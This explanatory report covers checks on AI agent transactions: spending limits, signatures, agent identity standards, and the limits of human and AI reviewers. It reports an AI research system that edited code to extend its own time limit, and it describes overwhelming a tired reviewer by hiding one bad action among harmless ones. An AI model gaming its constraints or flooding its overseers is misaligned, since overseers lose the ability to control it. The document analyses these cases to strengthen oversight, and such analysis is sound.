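# Verifying AI agent transactions at machine speed

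## What must be checked when AI agents transact

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, often in many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from other software by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and plans again. A program that sends a model one question and prints the answer has no such loop, so it is not an agent. The software around the model turns its output into actions and can pause for someone's approval before running them.

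An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The counterparty is the merchant, service or other agent it deals with. A transaction is any action that commits the principal to a counterparty, such as an order, a payment or a delegated task. Comparing prices is not a transaction because it commits the principal to nothing.

A firm whose agents deal only with one another can inspect and halt all of them. Reid and colleagues point out that it cannot do this with other organisations' agents. A supplier that gets an order from an unknown buyer's agent cannot look inside the agent and must rely on whatever evidence comes with the order.

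### How much agents already buy

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. On October 21, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up in a month and a half. Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users shopped with Muse, and their average purchase was over $200.

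OpenAI announced on December 2 that its personal agents, Dots, were open to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Plus and Pro subscribers in the US can approve a Dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI presents the wallet as a joint project with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets the agent pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

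In Europe, Visa announced live agent payments in July with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and Danske Bank and Mastercard have completed Denmark's first payment made entirely by an agent. Both examples come from *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), a talk written for Nordic merchants.

AI agents still make only a small share of purchases. Stripe, a large payment processor, recorded $20 million of agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, two thousand times as much. *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (International Business Times, 2026) puts autonomous agents at under 1% of the weekend's transactions. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin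 transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. It also quotes Visa's chief executive as saying that the business "remains very small". Lack of trust may be part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions.

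*Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention company Forter across its own network of merchants, reports that agent orders over the long weekend were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Forter does not give the starting number, which must have been tiny. The order sizes are more reliable. Forter's 90-day average for Muse, $229, agrees with Meta's own figure, and the average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for purchases people made directly.

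### A purchasing agent with two limits

Visa expects business-to-business payments, especially automatic invoice payments, to be among the first uses of agents to see significant commercial adoption. Suppose a firm uses an agent to keep its stockrooms full. Each day the agent places 5,000 orders with many suppliers, at an average of $40 per order, for a total of $200,000. The firm limits each order to $200 and total daily spending to $250,000. If the agent works evenly around the clock, it places an order about every 17 seconds.

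Most of those orders are routine, and any one of them could go wrong without much harm. The problem is that nobody at the firm sees each order individually.

### Six questions

Birch says merchants should check which agent placed an order, who it is acting for, and whether that person actually told it to place the order. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he calls for a verifiable identity for every agent, limits set by a human, and a way to trace each action to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority.

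Neither list quite fits a firm that buys in bulk, because the firm gives its agent a budget and a stock list instead of instructing it to place each order. Whether the agent had permission and whether the order made sense are therefore separate matters, and a full check covers six questions.

1. *Which agent is acting?* The supplier needs to tell the firm's agent from an impostor. Shopping agents have made this harder within a few months. In the week of November 23, 80% of agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' ordinary web pages, where the agent fills in the forms as a shopper would. In the week of September 7, before Muse, the share was 15%. The rest used protocols built for agents.

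2. *For whom?* Agents have no money, rights or liabilities, as Birch observes, so behind each one stands a person or company whose account pays. If that company turns out to be an empty shell, a perfect proof of the agent's identity is "a well-signed statement about nobody".

3. *With what permission?* Here that means the two spending limits, and perhaps a list of approved suppliers and an expiry date, which the firm can put into a signed mandate. A supplier can test the $200 limit against the order in hand. It cannot test the daily limit, because it does not see what the agent has bought elsewhere that day. Only the firm, or a payment provider that handles all the orders, can add them up.

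4. *Does the act fit what the principal wanted?* An order for $38 of gloves in the wrong size comes from the right agent and breaks no limit. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models from 12 laboratories on 15 shopping tasks, in which the model had to find out from a conversation what the customer needed and decline to buy if nothing suited. The models failed 42.8% of the runs; the best passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. These rates probably overstate the trouble for a stockroom agent, which reorders known items. They also count lucky guesses as failures, since a model had to learn enough to justify its choice.

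5. *Did it happen as recorded?* The agent's log may show 40 boxes and the supplier's 400. A record that the agent alone wrote is weak evidence, because the fault that produced a bad order can also produce a bad entry.

6. *Can anyone stop it or reverse it?* To stop an agent is to withdraw its permission, so that the next order fails. To reverse a transaction is to undo one that has gone through, by cancellation, refund or card dispute. The firm may be able to do the first in a moment and the second not at all, if the payment has reached finality, the point after which the system that carried it can no longer take it back.

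### Hashes, signatures and credentials

Cryptography helps a great deal with identity, permission and records. It hardly helps with the gloves.

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. A hash function takes an input of any length, whether a one-line order or a year of accounts, and computes an output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Anyone who keeps a file's hash can therefore detect later changes to the file.

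A hash alone does not show who made the file. To show that, the firm generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. Software uses the data and the private key to compute a code called a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

In a toy version, the order is for 3 boxes at $38, and a crude hash adds up the digits to get 3 + 3 + 8 = 14. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7.

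- To sign, the agent's software raises 14 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 20. It sends the order with the 20 attached.
- To check, the supplier's software raises 20 to the power of 3, which makes 8,000, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 14. The digits of the order also add up to 14, so the signature is valid.

If somebody changes the price to $58 on the way, the digits add up to 16 but the signature still yields 14, so the supplier rejects the order.

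The toy scheme is easy to cheat. A price of $83 would pass because it has the same digits as $38, so real systems use hash functions for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can also work out the private key from the public one. Real keys of this kind, called RSA keys, use numbers more than 600 digits long, too long to factor by any known practical method.

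A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but not that they were authorized to use the key. A copy of the signed message would also pass the check, so each order needs a unique number, and the supplier has to refuse repeats.

The supplier must also check whose key the agent is using. It can do this with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about someone or something that software can check without asking the issuer each time. For example, a business registry could sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to the firm. The firm could then use that key to sign a second statement, that another key belongs to its purchasing agent, which may spend up to $200 an order until the end of the year. The agent presents both statements. The supplier checks the first with the registry's public key, which it already has, and the second with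 the firm's key. It then sends the agent a random number to sign, to make sure that the agent holds the key in the statement and has not just copied the document. These checks are arithmetic that a computer does in a small fraction of a second. Cancellation is harder to check, because a credential that the firm has cancelled still carries a valid signature. The supplier will accept it unless it also consults an up-to-date list of cancellations or the credential expires quickly.

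### Before, during and after

Checks can take place before, during or after a transaction. Before an order is sent, software can compare it with the agent's limits and hold it back if it exceeds them. A monitor that detects something odd after the order is sent can often still cancel it, while the supplier has accepted but not shipped it or the bank has reserved the money but not paid it. Later checks include comparing invoices with deliveries, audits and disputes.

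Only the first of these can prevent the loss altogether. A later check has to recover it, and recovery depends on suppliers who take goods back and payments that can still be undone. Meanwhile the agent goes on ordering. A person who misreads a catalogue makes one bad purchase and may notice when the parcel arrives; an agent with the same misreading repeats it every 17 seconds until something stops it. If every order after a fault is bad, the sum at risk is the number of orders per hour, times their average value, times the hours before the check. For the firm's agent this gives:

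| Delay before the check | Orders placed | At the usual $40 | At the $200 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 or 4 | about $140 | about $700 |
| 1 hour | 208 | about $8,300 | about $42,000 |
| 6 hours | 1,250 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 day | 5,000 at $40; 1,250 at $200 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

The last column shows a thief who has taken over the agent and keeps every order just within the rules. The daily limit stops the spending after six hours, if software enforces it before each order runs. The thief could reach the same total much sooner, because neither limit restricts how fast the agent buys.

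Late checks are still necessary because some facts do not exist earlier. Nobody can confirm before an order that the supplier will ship the right gloves. Early checks also delay good orders along with bad ones. If a careful check takes 30 seconds and an order arrives every 17 seconds, a single checker falls behind from the first minute, and 5,000 orders a day need nearly 42 hours of checking. Two copies of a program can keep up. A team of people would need five full eight-hour shifts and part of a sixth every day, with no pauses, to check one agent's orders.

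## How much of the work human reviewers can check

If each reviewer spends six hours a day checking orders, the firm needs seven reviewers to spend 30 seconds on each of its agent's 5,000 daily orders. A firm with a thousand such agents would need about 6,900 reviewers.

Thirty seconds is a realistic estimate of how long a person takes to review one agent action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse 960 actions proposed by agents that handled email, documents and procurement. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much the screen showed.

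The firm could also afford to have a person look at every order. At $30 an hour, seven reviewers paid for eight hours cost $1,680 a day, less than 1% of the $200,000 that the agent spends. But the reviews would delay orders and protect the firm much less than it might expect.

### Why the queue grows

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the basic condition for human review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the time the reviewers have.

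Suppose the firm hires six reviewers instead of seven. Together they have 36 hours a day, enough to check 4,320 orders, so the backlog grows by 680 orders every day. After 30 days it reaches 20,400 orders, and a new order waits almost five days to be checked. The backlog keeps growing until the firm adds reviewers, shortens the checks or places fewer orders.

Seven reviewers can check 5,040 orders a day, which is just enough on average. But orders bunch together, and some take longer to check than others. If orders arrive at random during the reviewers' working hours, the standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about nine minutes. An eighth reviewer cuts the wait to less than half a minute. Orders that the agent places in the evening still wait until morning unless the firm pays for night shifts.

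Mistakes add to the queue as well. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that handles some tasks by hand and others with AI help. The AI reduces the average human time per task, but some of its errors get past review and come back later as long repair jobs. Tasks queued behind those jobs wait longer, so average waiting time can rise even as average working time falls.

The acceptable wait depends on what the agent does in the meantime. *SARC* (2026), a design for building controls into agents, requires every rule that hands a decision to a person to state how long the action stays reversible. If no answer comes within that time, the software refuses the action. When reviewers are too busy to answer, the firm therefore misses purchases it needed, such as an order of gloves. If silence counted as approval instead, those purchases would go through without review.

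Naito also proves that if the work grows by a steady percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount, extra staff only postpone the problem. With 30% annual growth and otherwise constant staff, doubling the team delays the problem by 2.6 years. The proof applies where outsiders decide how much work arrives. That includes a supplier that takes orders from anybody's agent, but not the firm, which can tell its own agent to order less often.

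Reviewers who cannot keep up may check less. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### The 1,053-tester study

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to approve commands one at a time unless they chose another setting. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for most individual and team subscribers to an AI reviewer, a model that allows or blocks another agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

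Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its AI reviewer.

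The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If these testers had acted as a second check on the AI reviewer, they would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it let through.

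People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be a selection effect, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. A stockroom reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order reaches the fiftieth after 25 minutes.

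Anthropic sells the AI reviewer that won this comparison. The artificial setting also probably lowered the human score, because the testers were paid to finish a coding task rather than guard a system, and none of their own code was at risk. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also for programming, where a dangerous line can be hard to read. An order for 400 boxes instead of 40 is easier to read, but may be no easier to judge for a reviewer who doesn't know the stockroom.

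Still, 13.6% is so low that even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands at work as in this artificial setting, they would miss more than half.

### What people approve in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

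A 97% approval rate for commands doesn't by itself show that users approve them without checking. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve the same share. Users may also reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, even if it isn't dangerous. Still, the difference in approval rates between commands and plans suggests that people engage with plans, which they can compare with what they wanted.

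Users' settings are better evidence that they are tired of prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A company that gives its agent more freedom because people keep clicking "approve" may therefore be assuming trust that they don't have.

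Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for part of the gap.

### Reviewing purchases

Two smaller studies tested tasks closer to purchasing, and people did better in both. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the actions broke one of the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens, and fewer unsafe actions got through when the screen showed more useful information. The last column of this table applies the median times to the firm's 5,000 orders, again assuming that each person reviews for six hours.

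| What the screen showed | Median time | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exact details of the action | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 10.0% | 6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 12.5% | 9 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's effect | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 14.2% | 8 |

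Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain, because only 20 people used each.

Refusals of harmless actions matter more in a stockroom than they did in the study. Suppose 5 of the day's 5,000 orders are bad. With the best screen and these error rates, reviewers would stop about 4 of the bad orders and refuse about 700 good ones. Real reviewers would soon learn that nearly every order is fine and would refuse far fewer, but they would then miss more of the bad ones.

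Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually let through 40% of the overreaching actions. About a third of them accepted a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, and about a third accepted $12 of travel insurance.

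In these studies people stopped between 45% and 76% of the bad actions, far more than in Anthropic's study. But each person made only 12 or 18 decisions, supervising was their whole task, and bad actions were common. A stockroom reviewer makes 720 decisions a day, nearly all of them about good orders, so Anthropic's study is probably the better guide to how well reviewers stay attentive, even though it is about code.

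### A model of fatigue

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when software decides which actions to send to a person and the person gets tired. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on n, the number of reviews done so far:

chance of a catch = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do while still catching every dangerous action. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it levels off at 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions through the 25th review, half at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Someone who checked 720 orders in a day would catch about a quarter of the bad ones on average. The formula doesn't account for rest, so taking breaks doesn't change the result.

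Turan applied the formula to 125 actions of a coding agent, most of which were dangerous or needed approval. A model gave each action a risk score, and the software sent those above a threshold to the reviewer and let the rest run. A low threshold tires the reviewer, while a high one lets more dangerous actions run without review. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending 64% of the actions to review worked best, but 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. Sending every action to review was less safe, with 57% of the dangerous ones getting through.

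A thief can exploit this by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious system sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, so 50 harmless actions add 44 reviews and give the bad action a 40% chance of approval. A system that sends only 26% of harmless actions keeps that chance at zero until the thief adds about a hundred of them.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind all of these results and did not test any human reviewers. If the model assumed that people never tire, full review would be the best policy. Turan alone decided which of the 125 actions were dangerous. To see how far reviewers might disagree, Turan had an AI model label the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The three sets of labels agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

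The curve falls, as the results in Anthropic's study do, but it starts much too high. Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, while the fresh testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17%.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong, may partly explain that 17%. Fatigue cannot explain it, because the testers had only just begun, but even a rested reviewer can have this bias. The agent has already chosen the gloves, filled in the quantity and written a sensible reason, and a reviewer who starts from that answer is more likely to agree with it.

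*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to a longer-term loss of skill. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more work a machine takes over, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs help. For example, a buyer who used to order gloves knows which supplier changes its sizes without notice, but may forget after two years of approving an agent's orders. A newly hired reviewer would never have learned it. The paper supports the claim with research on several kinds of automation, but most of the evidence does not come from people who supervise AI agents, so it is unclear how fast such skills fade.

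Reviewers may catch a smaller share of mistakes as agents improve. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, that people become complacent about a system that is nearly always right. Halving an agent's mistakes can therefore reduce the number of losses by less than half.

### Checking as the scarce input

Economists would expect the cost of human checking to matter more as other costs fall. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result also falls, but much less, because it depends on people's time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore grows. Catalini and colleagues conclude that value will move from doing the work to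 verifying that it was done properly, and to insuring the buyer in case it wasn't.

A 30-second check by a reviewer paid $30 an hour costs 25 cents. If an agent needs $1 of computing to place an order, the check is a fifth of the total cost. If the computing falls to one cent, the check is 96% of the total and becomes an obvious place to save money. Competitors that skip the check will have lower costs until something goes wrong. In *Seeing real value from AI*, an article for MIT Sloan, Murray reports that Catalini describes this as technical debt that "at some point" comes due. Murray also describes a "missing junior loop", in which fewer people gain the experience they would need to check entry-level work if AI takes it over.

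The argument is a theoretical model, and it is stronger for some checks than for others. Software can test a signature or a spending limit for almost nothing, and that cost is also falling. Human time is the bottleneck when someone has to judge whether an order makes sense, though an AI reviewer may do part of that work. Catalini and his co-authors call this a tempting shortcut, because two systems that share the same assumptions can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's results are more encouraging, at least for blatant dangers, but they do not show whether the AI reviewer and the agent tend to make the same mistakes, because the dangerous commands came from the experimenters, not the agent.

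### The case for keeping people

Passi and Singh, like Mitchell and colleagues, think companies have given reviewers an impossible job and should change that job. Neither group concludes that people should stop reviewing.

Their main reason is that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system by the company Sakana AI that ran into a time limit on its experiments. It was supposed to make the experiments faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead. A rule against that trick is easy to write afterwards, but somebody first has to notice that the result came from a trick.

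Passi and Singh studied people who test agents in a computational biology laboratory. They conclude that a supervisor needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it and have time to step in. A stop button meets only part of these needs, and a person given the button without the rest mainly serves to take the blame. The firm's seven reviewers would be in this position if their manager expected each of them to approve 720 transactions a day and then blamed whoever approved a bad one.

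Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers add pauses at important decisions and show reviewers the information they need to judge them. They also propose that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognize their own fatigue and have them regularly practice doing the work themselves. These proposals are reasonable, and Hossain and colleagues' results support giving reviewers better information. There is much less evidence that rotation or training would raise a rate like 13.6% to anywhere near 89%. The strongest reason to keep people involved may be that a court, a supplier or an angry customer needs someone with the authority to admit a mistake and correct it.

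### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias.

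Article 14 requires human oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but it does not require a person to approve every action. It sets a specific number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt from this rule.

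The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed it to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months. Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

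Article 14 probably doesn't cover an agent that orders gloves. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, and ordinary purchasing is not among them. An agent that decides who gets a loan would be covered.

Where Article 14 does apply, awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, because a warning on the screen does not give a reviewer who has only 30 seconds any more time. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty to make people aware of the bias mainly on providers and pays too little attention to system design and the conditions of use. It also argues that such a duty is difficult to enforce. A regulator could instead measure how many planted errors reviewers catch, but the Article sets no such test.

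### Where human review still works

People can check an agent's work if they make fewer, broader decisions. The firm's buyer can spend an hour on next month's stock list, which covers about 150,000 orders and specifies which gloves to stock, in which sizes and quantities, and from which suppliers.

Some evidence supports having human reviewers check agents' plans. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents back to the original error. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 56 runs, the original error was in a plan or a policy, so restarting from a saved copy would only have repeated it. However, an AI model did the tracing, and most of the tasks were research questions, not purchases. Plan review would also miss errors made when an agent carries out a good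 plan badly.

A person can also set spending limits once, provided they actually decide instead of deferring the choice. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, including spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, this group stopped fewer unrequested actions than people who had no rules and decided on each action individually. A limit of $200 an order helps the firm only if software refuses any order above it.

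Human reviewers can still check large, unusual or irreversible decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on. If the firm sends its reviewer 1% of orders, such as first purchases from a new supplier, that is 50 a day. At five minutes each, one person can check them in a little over four hours. A company with a thousand agents would need about 690 reviewers to check the same share, so it has to be stricter about what counts as unusual.

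Reid and colleagues recommend a fixed maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add staff. They also recommend planting known errors in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is really checking orders, but if the reviewer approved 17 of 20 bad orders planted in a month, the firm would know that the checks weren't real.

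The order for gloves in the wrong size never reaches this reviewer. It costs $38, goes to a familiar supplier and looks like every other order, so a person will see it only if software flags it or a random sample includes it.

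## Checking which agent is acting and who answers for it

Suppose a firm's agent orders 40 boxes of gloves through a supplier's website, and nobody at the firm sees the order. The supplier's web server also receives requests from people, search engines and thieves, but the supplier's software can at least check where the order came from.

Websites have mostly recognized automated visitors by their network address and by the User-Agent, a line of text in which a program names itself. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that neither is good enough, because anyone can copy another program's User-Agent and network addresses often belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers. A separate password for each website would be more reliable, but an agent that visits thousands of shops would need thousands of them.

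### One signed request

HTTP Message Signatures is an internet standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, which Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are drafting, applies it to agents and other automated visitors. The agent's software adds a signature to its request, along with a web address where the supplier can find the public key and a list of the parts it signed. The list also includes the key's ID, the time of signing and the time the signature expires.

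Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth. Both require a one-time number and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. Merchants can leave the checking to a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers handle requests before they reach the website. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list what Cloudflare does with a request from one of these agents:

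1. It confirms that the request contains a signature and the list of signed parts.
2. It reads the key's ID and looks for its own copy of the public key. If it has none, it fetches the key from a directory that Visa or Mastercard runs.
3. It confirms that the current time falls between signing and expiry.
4. It checks that nobody has recently used the same one-time number.
5. It checks the tag.
6. It rebuilds, from the request it received, the exact text that the agent should have signed.
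7. It verifies the signature on that text with the public key.

The website then decides how to handle the request. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block an agent with a valid signature. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat a request as "unverified", not invalid, when they can't fetch the key. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since most web requests have none.

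Meunier and Major give no timings for these steps, but checking a signature is fast. Cloudflare checks Ed25519 signatures here. When Daniel Bernstein and colleagues introduced that method in 2011, they measured about 273,000 processor cycles per check, or roughly a tenth of a millisecond on the chips of the time. Fetching a key over the network takes far longer, so websites keep copies.

### What the signature covers

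Web Bot Auth doesn't require the agent's signature to cover the order, as it did in the earlier toy example. An agent can comply by signing little more than the supplier's web address, and that signature stays valid for any request to the supplier until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.

The one-time number stops repeats, but it doesn't reveal a change to the original request. If the agent signs only the address and someone along the way changes 40 boxes to 400, all seven checks still pass. Encryption keeps outsiders from making that change, but a company that decrypts the request to forward it could still make it.

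The remedy is to add a hash of the order and sign that too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated visitors only read pages, but it should be compulsory for purchasing agents. Visa's protocol adds signatures for recognizing the customer and for payment, but a supplier still needs to know which signature covers the quantity.

Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, warned that signed requests might not be secure enough for this use, and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. A copied signature would then fail on any other connection. The September 2026 draft still works without this tie, which makes it easier to install.

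### How widely agents sign

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, records that its working group approved the current draft on September 1, 2026. The group was supposed to deliver its specifications by April 30, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog.

Companies are using it anyway. The blog lists Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel among those that check signatures. Agents were slower to adopt signing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six others presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Those findings predate Muse and Dots, and card networks now give developers a stronger reason to sign.

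Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents had made live purchases in Europe, but did not say how many. Independent merchants such as the travel site lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers recognized the agents through the protocol and Visa's directory. The cardholders proved their identity with passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on a device.

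Payment processors are still testing. On November 18, Visa began a second phase in Asia-Pacific with more than 50 partners, including Stripe and Adyen. FinWave Japan (2026) reports that the partners will test in live conditions how to recognize trusted agents, and that more partners will join through 2027. Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026) describes a similar expansion to European merchants and payment companies.

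### From a key to a company

Besides checking the signature, the supplier wants to know whom to bill, and whom to sue if the bill goes unpaid.

In Web Bot Auth, an agent's identity is the web address where it publishes its keys. The address lets a supplier recognize an agent it has dealt with before, even after the agent changes keys. It is much less useful for judging an unfamiliar agent, because a swindler can register a respectable-sounding domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. When suppliers block that domain, the swindler can register another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognize them.

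Certificates, signed statements like the business registry's in the earlier example, can add a name. Many website certificates confirm only that someone controls the domain, but for others the authority must also check the company. Pauly (2026) asked an IETF working group whether to take up a proposal to let an agent send its certificates with its request.

Decentralized identifiers work without a central authority. The owner creates an identifier and publishes a file of public keys for it somewhere such as a website or a blockchain. The owner can then easily change keys or providers. But a fraudster can create an identifier as easily as the firm can, so the supplier still needs a signed statement about the owner from somebody it trusts.

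A registry admits only agents that someone has vetted. Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce* says that agents must register and pass verification before any transaction on its network, so a supplier that trusts Mastercard can trust its list. But the network decides which agents to admit, and a company that pays by bank transfer may not have its agent on any card network's list.

GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes "agent mandate credentials" that don't depend on the method of payment. GLEIF is the foundation behind Legal Entity Identifiers, a global system of identification codes for companies. The codes already help banks identify the companies they deal with, and a newer version lets software verify them cryptographically. The proposed credentials would link an agent to a company with one of these codes and show what authority the company had given the agent. The glove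 supplier could then follow signed statements from the agent's key to the company's entry in the register.

GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often for short periods, so companies will need to issue and cancel credentials frequently. It says this could be difficult if an outside organization has to approve each one. Under its proposal, a company would verify its identity once and then issue credentials to its agents itself. So far this is a design with ideas for pilot projects, including one for supplier payments, and GLEIF presents it as a contribution to debate.

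### "Know your agent"

Banks have long had to know their customers, and payment companies now use the phrase "know your agent" for similar checks on software. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, Visa's Rubail Birwadker describes a "root of trust" that links a verified person or business to the agent and to the payment credential it uses.

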